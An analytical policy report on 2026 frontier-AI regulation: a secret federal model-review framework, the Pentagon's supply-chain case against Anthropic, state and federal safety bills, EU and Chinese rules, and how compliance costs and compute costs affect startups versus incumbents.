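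*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials previewed the framework in August to a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

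A developer that has read the framework can run similar tests in advance, plan for the wait and tell investors when it expects to sell the model, while one that hasn't must guess. The difference might be only a few weeks per model, but the newest models don't stay ahead of their rivals for long.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarizes an Axios report, based on leaks from three sources, that the review covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. It also says the company's own employees face limits on using a new model during the 30 days. Those limits would matter a great deal to a developer that uses each model to help build the next.

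An exemption for open models would be a relief to startups that publish or build on them, and it may explain why officials didn't invite open-model developers to the preview. But it fits poorly with the purpose of the review, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model if testers later find something alarming. The order's text doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so officials could presumably drop the exemption as quietly as they adopted it.

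The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would affect testing like Britain's.

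Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the tests classified. A published list of hacking tasks would show attackers what American agencies worry about, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Neither reason would justify secrecy about how long the wait is, what rights a developer has if it disagrees with the NSA, or how officials select trusted partners.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

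When Lutnick sent his letter, the Pentagon had already been fighting Anthropic for months. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose.

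On 27 February Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. In early March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

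It relied on two laws. Anthropic challenged each in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Sabotage or other manipulation of a product by anyone |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
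| Decision | 27 August: designation illegal | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Why the judges thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Rita Lin, the judge in California, accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked, but objected to the additional punishment. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she pointed to an internal Pentagon memo that raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* cites as further evidence that, days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology. It is hard to see why he would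 want to do that if he suspected the company of sabotage.

The judges in Washington applied a broader law. Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would fail when the military needed it. Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her description of the choice contractors now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

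The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Developers of commercial models routinely train them to refuse some requests, so almost any developer that sells to the military might meet the definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) observes that a law associated with hostile suppliers may now apply to American ones whose restrictions hinder the government. However, the law covers only what the government and its contractors buy, so officials cannot use it to stop a company from training a model or selling it to everyone else.

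In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since challenged the Washington ruling, and warns contractors that they face legal and practical trouble in the meantime. A small contractor that built its software on Claude has to rebuild it or give up defence work, although it had no part in the dispute.

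### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on 29 September, four days after the Washington court ruled against Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

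On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Trump had said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord. Because the promises are voluntary, Clayton's influence over the companies will depend mostly on powers that other officials hold, such as Lutnick's power over exports.

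Five of the six signatories develop frontier models, and the sixth sells chips to most of them. No startup signed, and the accord doesn't bind non-signatories, so it doesn't restrict startups directly. It could still affect them if banks, insurers or government buyers began to expect any AI developer to have an external auditor, because an audit costs a small company a larger share of its budget.

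### Favouritism, burden or discretion

The evidence that the government favours incumbents is mixed. Officials briefed three large developers on the draft order, showed the finished framework to a selected group and signed an accord with six of the industry's largest companies. This gave incumbents better information and easier access to officials than their smaller rivals had. But an incumbent also lost its best product for 19 days, and the two developers whose releases officials held up in June were both incumbents. Anthropic had even helped to develop the approach behind the June order.

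The same facts can support the opposite view, that the government burdens incumbents and spares everyone else. A startup faces no review if its model's hacking ability falls below the NSA's threshold. If the leaks are right, a startup that publishes its model's weights is also exempt. Altman has said he wants safety duties to fall on a handful of companies, and federal reviews have worked roughly that way so far. But restrictions on incumbents also affect their customers. A startup that ran its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, without notice and without having broken any rule.

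Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, suggested a third danger when Trump signed the order. In remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, he warned that the government's role in choosing partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Ten days later the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, which it was already fighting in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out the company, and that some people suspected a connection with the Pentagon dispute.

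That suspicion is plausible but unproven. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated, but her ruling concerned Hegseth's decisions in February and March, not Lutnick's in June. Commerce had a real jailbreak report to act on, and it lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, while the two lawsuits were still going on. A purely vindictive administration would probably have kept them. OpenAI also had to limit a release, even though it was on better terms with the government.

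The power the government gained in 2026 still seems best described as discretion, whether or not it has abused it. Officials use a secret threshold to decide which models need a review, help choose who gets early access, and have shown that they can suspend a model already on sale by sending a letter. They may send a request to a company in good standing where they would send another company an order, and no company can look up in advance what would satisfy them.

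Broad official discretion tends to favour large companies, even when officials have no wish to help them. Within 18 days of the June letter, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, held daily meetings with the government and trained a new classifier. It had executives whom officials knew by name and lawyers who could fight the Pentagon in two courts at once. A startup with forty employees and a similar model would have received the same letter with almost none of these resources. Its investors would know this and might decide not to fund the model.

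Anthropic objected more to the process than to the government's power over releases. In its 12 June statement, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law would need published criteria, a deadline for officials and some way to appeal. Small developers need these protections more than Anthropic does. An executive order can't create a right of appeal to the courts, so Congress would have to.

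## Which developers state, congressional, European and Chinese rules cover

By the end of 2026, three American states had passed safety laws for frontier developers. None requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, and all three place their heaviest duties on the companies with the most revenue. Stricter bills were pending in Congress, but none had passed. The European Union and China also have binding rules, which cover smaller companies as well.

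### California's vetoed bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It had no revenue test, so it would have applied to a startup with no sales that trained such a model.

Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model's weights and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

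Few startups could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered. Those that campaigned against it worried mostly about the models they built on. They feared that Meta might stop publishing its models' weights if it became liable for what strangers did with them. They also feared that a startup that fine-tuned someone else's model might become the legally responsible developer, and that a new state agency might later lower the thresholds.

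Wiener's amendments addressed much of this criticism. They limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would be responsible for it only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. In August he dropped the new agency and the criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Starting in 2027, the state could still change the compute threshold, but not the $100 million minimum.

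That minimum would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, a run at the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so any model above the threshold also exceeds the $100 million minimum. Below $1.44 per chip-hour, a company could pass 10^26 FLOP for less than $100 million and stay exempt. The later state laws dropped the cost minimum, so smaller companies will be able to afford runs that cross their compute threshold as prices fall.

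Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. This was nearly the opposite of the startups' complaint. A law that followed his reasoning literally would have covered more small developers.

### The state laws that passed

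A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and added a revenue test. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. It may not make false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who raise certain safety concerns. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.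 The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that files its report late faces little direct punishment.

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047 and covered developers based on their spending on computing. Amendments agreed when Governor Hochul signed it brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 made it the first state to require annual independent audits of developers' compliance with their safeguards, starting in 2028. SB 315 appears to follow the same two-tier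 structure.

A revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it also exempts well-funded companies that sell nothing. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. Such a company could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and face only California's lighter duties. Legislators who want to exempt startups may accept this, even though a company's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its model is.

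### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most developed federal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates. A developer has to meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier.

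| Tier | Test | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Public report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; annual outside audit; registration and a fee; quarterly reports on internal use |
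| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier |

The top tier starts at about $1.7 billion in annual revenue and $3.3 billion in annual spending, both averaged over three years. The middle tier's annual revenue threshold is only $17 million, so in practice membership depends on the spending test.

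A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration. Registration resembles a licence, but the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a company that files a complete and truthful statement and pays the fee. If the company is private, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, which would include many startups' main investors.

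The Foundation for American Innovation explains that a large developer's outside auditor checks only whether the company follows the framework it wrote for itself. A very large developer has an outside verifier, who judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

1. The verifier shows the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry, submits its methods and obtains a licence.
2. The developer hires it and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
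3. At least every six months, the verifier reports whether the expected benefits of the developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risks.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge the answer. Commerce receives the results within 30 days of the original report.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

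Only the secretary, not the verifier, can block a model. The secretary does so through an emergency order, which can apply to any of the three tiers. The danger must be imminent. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same figures, according to its definitions on Counsel Stack.

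The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Courts could review final orders, but could review provisional ones only on constitutional grounds. Under this bill, Anthropic's 18-day suspension in June could therefore have ended before a judge reviewed it.

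Still, the bill would provide much of what was missing in June: a written basis for the order, conditions for lifting it, deadlines and eventual court review. It would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Those officials could not send an export-control letter based on such a risk, but they could probably still send one that cited a different danger, such as ordinary espionage.

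The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so startups would know that only Congress could extend the law to smaller companies. This would also keep the department from responding to the problem *Certified Safe* identified, that building a dangerous model takes less and less computing.

### Mandatory review, a shutdown power and a ban

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require much more of a small frontier developer. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that it covers models above 10^26 FLOP and fines a company $1 million for each day it operates one without government clearance. The bill has no revenue test. Fines for 50 days would equal a full year's revenue for a startup that makes $50 million a year, and 0.1% of a year's revenue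 for a company that makes $50 billion.

The Energy Department would run the tests. Its plan for future oversight would also have to propose ways to monitor hardware and cloud computing, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. LegisLetter records no floor debate on the bill. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced a year later, takes a similar approach to approval before release.

OpenAI proposed a softer form of mandatory review in June 2026. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate a frontier model before release, but it couldn't block the model. The developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so a slow evaluation couldn't keep a startup waiting indefinitely. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critical markup of the plan, concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's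 staffing.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exempt every newly released system, because it wouldn't have earned anything yet. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to outsiders, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

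The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the clearest exception to the tendency to treat companies differently by size. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 3 September, with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor. It would forbid any person or organization to develop or deploy superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had working rules. MeriTalk says the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

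The ban would stop OpenAI and Anthropic as completely as a startup, so it can't be a plan to reserve superintelligence for incumbents. It could still help incumbents for a while if existing models stayed on sale, because they would keep earning money from those models while challengers waited for permission to build.

### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that Congress referred the FRONTIER Act to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package that could reach the floor in December. The election gave Democrats less reason to accept a compromise now, because they will control both chambers in January.

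On 19 November Trahan outlined a stricter version, which would expand independent verification, let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She hadn't yet published the new text, and she may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate bipartisan AI safety bill, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

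Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed before the session ends. Any bill that hasn't passed when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

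### The effort to override state laws

Industry groups have put much of their effort into preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt at preemption, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

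President Trump then tried to do part of this without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force.

Obernolte and Trahan tried preemption again in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from which the FRONTIER Act later grew. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that for three years the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the wording could reach all three state frontier laws. In exchange, the largest developers would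 have faced federal duties. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists $500 million in revenue as the only test for those duties.

The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause stops states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Trahan's November revision would keep any state law that protects the public more than the federal law does. The News International reports that Anthropic's rival draft would override some state laws in the same areas.

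The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would help an ordinary startup less than campaigners for preemption suggest. The three laws it targets already exempt developers below 10^26 FLOP. California's AB 2013 does require developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. The June draft would have overridden it, but the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't, because AB 2013 isn't about catastrophic risk. The Act also wouldn't override state laws on child safety, discrimination or consumer protection, the ones a startup selling an AI product is most likely to encounter.

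### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add a model trained with less compute to the category because of its abilities or number of users.

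A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. It must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers don't need a certificate before training, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules.

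The European law has no revenue test, so it covers startups that American state laws would not. Outside estimates put Large 2, a 2024 model from the French startup Mistral, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The number of models above the European threshold is growing quickly. In 2025, the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning extrapolated trends in training compute and estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

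The EU's help for small companies goes mostly to those that sell AI products for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit. They get free, priority access to supervised test environments, simpler paperwork and lower fees for official assessments. Their maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, while for large companies it is whichever is higher. The 2024 text does not extend this lower cap to developers of general-purpose models, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €45 million in turnover, 3% is €1.35 million, so the maximum is €15 million, a third of its turnover. The Commission is supposed to consider proportionality when it sets a fine, and would be unlikely to impose the maximum on such a company for a first mistake.

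### China

China's rules apply to generative AI services that are open to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers such a service to people in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The measures do not cover research or internal use, and they have no compute threshold or exemption for small companies.

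The company applies through the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits information about its training data and safeguards, and the results of tests set out in a national standard. The tests use thousands of sample questions, many of them political, including some that the model must refuse to answer. Officials call the process a filing, but it works much like a licence, because a company that launches before completing it risks having its service taken down.

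By the end of 2024 the regulator had announced 302 completed filings, 238 of them from that year. The total passed 600 in November 2025. These figures count services, and one company may have several. The regulator doesn't publish refusals or withdrawn applications, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

China's process has not confined generative AI to a few large companies. The first group approved for public release, in August 2023, included the startups Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax alongside Baidu and ByteDance. A company building an app on a model that has completed a filing usually needs only a simpler local registration. The rules give the state control over what the models may output, and they may discourage founders who cannot know in advance what officials will accept.

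### One startup under each law

Suppose an American startup has $50 million in annual revenue, 120 employees and no controlling shareholder. It trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it in the United States and Europe. The final training run costs about $278 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about $392 million at November's composite price of $2.82. The company has spent $600 million on AI development over three years.

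| Law or bill | Status | What this startup would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed | Everything the bill required, including a safety protocol, shutdown capability and annual audits |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish a release report, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers; no framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with 72 hours to report an incident |
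| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits from 2028 | Probably the same lighter duties, with no annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In committee | Publish a release report, report incidents within 72 hours and obey emergency orders |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced 2025 | Take part in federal testing before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Nothing, because its revenue is below $500 million |
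| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Probably pause development until a regulator has rules |
| EU AI Act | In force | Notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties |
| Chinese measures | In force | Nothing unless it offers the model to the public in China |

The startup could easily move into the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Its three-year revenue is probably above $50 million already, so it stays out only because its spending is below $1 billion. If it trained a second model of the same size at $2.82 per chip-hour, its spending would reach $992 million before it paid for any more staff or experiments. Once its spending passed $1 billion, it would have 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor, though the whole industry would first get a one-year grace period.

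In Europe, the startup would cross the threshold a twentieth of the way through its training run, and it would have to notify the Commission even earlier if it already planned a run that large. It could avoid the EU's duties by not selling there, but would give up a large market. Of the laws in force, the EU's would therefore burden the startup the most, though it would not need permission to begin training.

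### What compliance costs

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect, so most estimates of compliance costs come from older or broader rules. The best-known European figures come from a study that consultants prepared for the European Commission in 2021. They listed the tasks a company would have to perform to sell a high-risk AI product, estimated the hours and multiplied them by wages. They estimated that setting up a quality-management system from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000.

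The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank funded partly by technology companies, used these figures to argue that a business with €10 million in turnover could face costs of up to €400,000, enough to cut its profits by 40%. Some of the study's researchers replied that this treated the most expensive case as typical, since many companies already have the required system and don't need a new one for each product. Both sides relied on assumptions, because no company had complied yet. Their estimates also concerned products such as hiring software, and a frontier developer's tests for biological or hacking risks would cost more.

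A much larger American estimate is less useful because it depends on assumptions about AI adoption and productivity, and it doesn't measure what any company spends on compliance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, most of which have little to do with frontier models.

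The burden of a cost also depends on what it is compared with. If the startup in the example needed ten extra safety staff at $400,000 a year each to meet EU rules, they would cost $4 million a year. That is 8% of its revenue but only about 1% of what it spent on its final training run at $2.82 per chip-hour. The cost looks bearable for a company that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars for computing. The staffing figures are invented, and they leave out the delay if the tests take longer than expected.

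The strongest evidence that a uniform rule can favour large companies comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg compared the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the EU's data-protection regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In the first week, the websites' use of them fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. The number of suppliers per website recovered by the end of the year, so at least part of the effect was temporary.

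### How the rules can reach exempt companies

The privacy study shows how a startup can lose business because of its customers' legal worries. A bank that buys AI services may require every supplier to provide an independent safety audit, because it would rather use one standard contract than work out which suppliers are exempt. The startup in the example would then need an audit that no American law requires of it. In Europe, developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build products on them, so even the developer of a model below the systemic-risk threshold has some paperwork.

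Developers may also struggle to find auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's plan relies on private assessors who would have to be organized from scratch. It suggests that the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem because its verifiers must be independent of the AI industry, and many of the people qualified to test frontier models have worked for the developers.

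The bill makes some allowance for the shortage, mainly for the largest developers. A very large developer doesn't need a verifier until a year after Commerce licenses the first one that can take on a client, but a large developer's deadline for its first audit applies even if no auditors are available. A startup that had just grown into the middle tier would have to compete for an auditor with bigger rivals offering the same experts longer and more valuable contracts. The bill does require Congress's auditors to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers and on barriers to new ones, so legislators would at least learn of a shortage of verifiers.

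Open-weight developers face a different difficulty, because many safety duties are written for developers that still control their models. The EU excuses developers of free, open models from part of the ordinary documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification that requires a new public report. That burden is minor, but an emergency order would be more serious because the developer couldn't recall published copies.

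Startups that build on those copies can't be sure how such an order would affect them. By default, it would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the original developer and anyone who knowingly acted together with it, which probably doesn't include an unrelated startup that downloaded the weights a year earlier. But the startup's lawyers, investors or cloud provider might not accept that uncertainty, and any of them could force it to switch to another model.

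## How far cost, rather than law, limits the number of frontier developers

A few companies dominated frontier AI before the United States had any safety rules for it. In September 2023, a month before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described a market led by OpenAI, with Google close behind and Anthropic also in contention. Large technology companies owned or funded all three.

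The United States again had almost no safety rules for frontier AI for most of 2025, because President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI that January and California's SB 53 didn't take effect until January 2026. Investors still put much of their money into a few companies. The Los Angeles Times' *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI* (2026) reported that the four largest deals accounted for more than 30% of the year's total. Safety rules may make entry harder, but they can't be the main reason so few companies train frontier models.

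### Why size helps

A developer pays once to train a model and can then sell it to any number of customers. Suppose that training and research cost $1 billion a year and that serving each customer costs another $50. A company with 100 million customers spends $60 per customer, while a company with 10 million spends $150. The smaller company must charge two and a half times as much for an equally good model, or lose money until it grows.

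Vipra and Korinek concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply the whole market more cheaply than several. They found other advantages for companies that started early. The same model can plan a holiday and check code, so a developer can spread its costs over many products. Large technology companies hold vast amounts of private data. A newcomer also has to hire some of its engineers from the leading companies, which have become more secretive about their methods.

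The two researchers rejected a Google engineer's claim, in a leaked May 2023 memo, that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from competitors. But they expected intense competition behind the frontier, where computing needs are lower and more engineers have the necessary skills.

Their argument assumed that answering a customer's question costs little, although they admitted this was hard to measure. Models now use much more computing per request because they reason at length and work for hours as agents. If serving a customer cost $500 instead of $50, the two companies in the example would spend $510 and $600 per customer, so the smaller one's disadvantage would shrink to 18%. But the smaller company would need far more chips to serve the same number of people.

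### What frontier development costs now

Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. The research organization Epoch AI later estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $490 million. It also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A startup that could afford one large run would still be able to pay for far fewer failed experiments than OpenAI.

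Almost no startups can afford the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first in September, at about 946 megawatts. That could power roughly 675,000 H100 chips, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. Those chips could carry out about 21 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, each lasting 90 days.

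In January the Los Angeles Times cited a projection that big technology companies would invest more than $500 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. By the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Not all of that spending will go to AI, but the total is about three and a half times what all American AI startups raised from venture investors in 2025.

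Even a well-funded startup can't always get computing power quickly, because chips are scarce and a new data centre may wait years for a grid connection. Companies that reserved chips and power early therefore have an advantage over newcomers with as much money.

### The cloud companies' stake

Startups that can't build data centres usually rent computing from a cloud company, and the largest cloud companies also develop AI models. The Federal Trade Commission studied three such relationships using records it ordered companies to provide. Its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

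FTC staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of this money on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". If a cloud company invested $4 billion and the developer had to spend $3 billion of it on that company's services, the investor would get most of its cash back as revenue and keep its shares. The developers got discounted computing, while the investors got shares, rights to some of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a say in decisions.

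The staff named three possible harms to competition. A cloud company might give less computing power to developers other than its partner. A developer might find it hard to change suppliers, because of its contract or because it had adapted its software to one company's chips. Cloud companies could also use their partners' technical and financial information to build competing models.

The staff called these "areas to watch" and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. They studied only three partnerships, using company records that ended in September 2024. The Commission released the report three days before the Biden administration left office, and two commissioners partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The study makes it plausible that startups without a cloud partner are at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that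 any cloud company refused to supply a startup.

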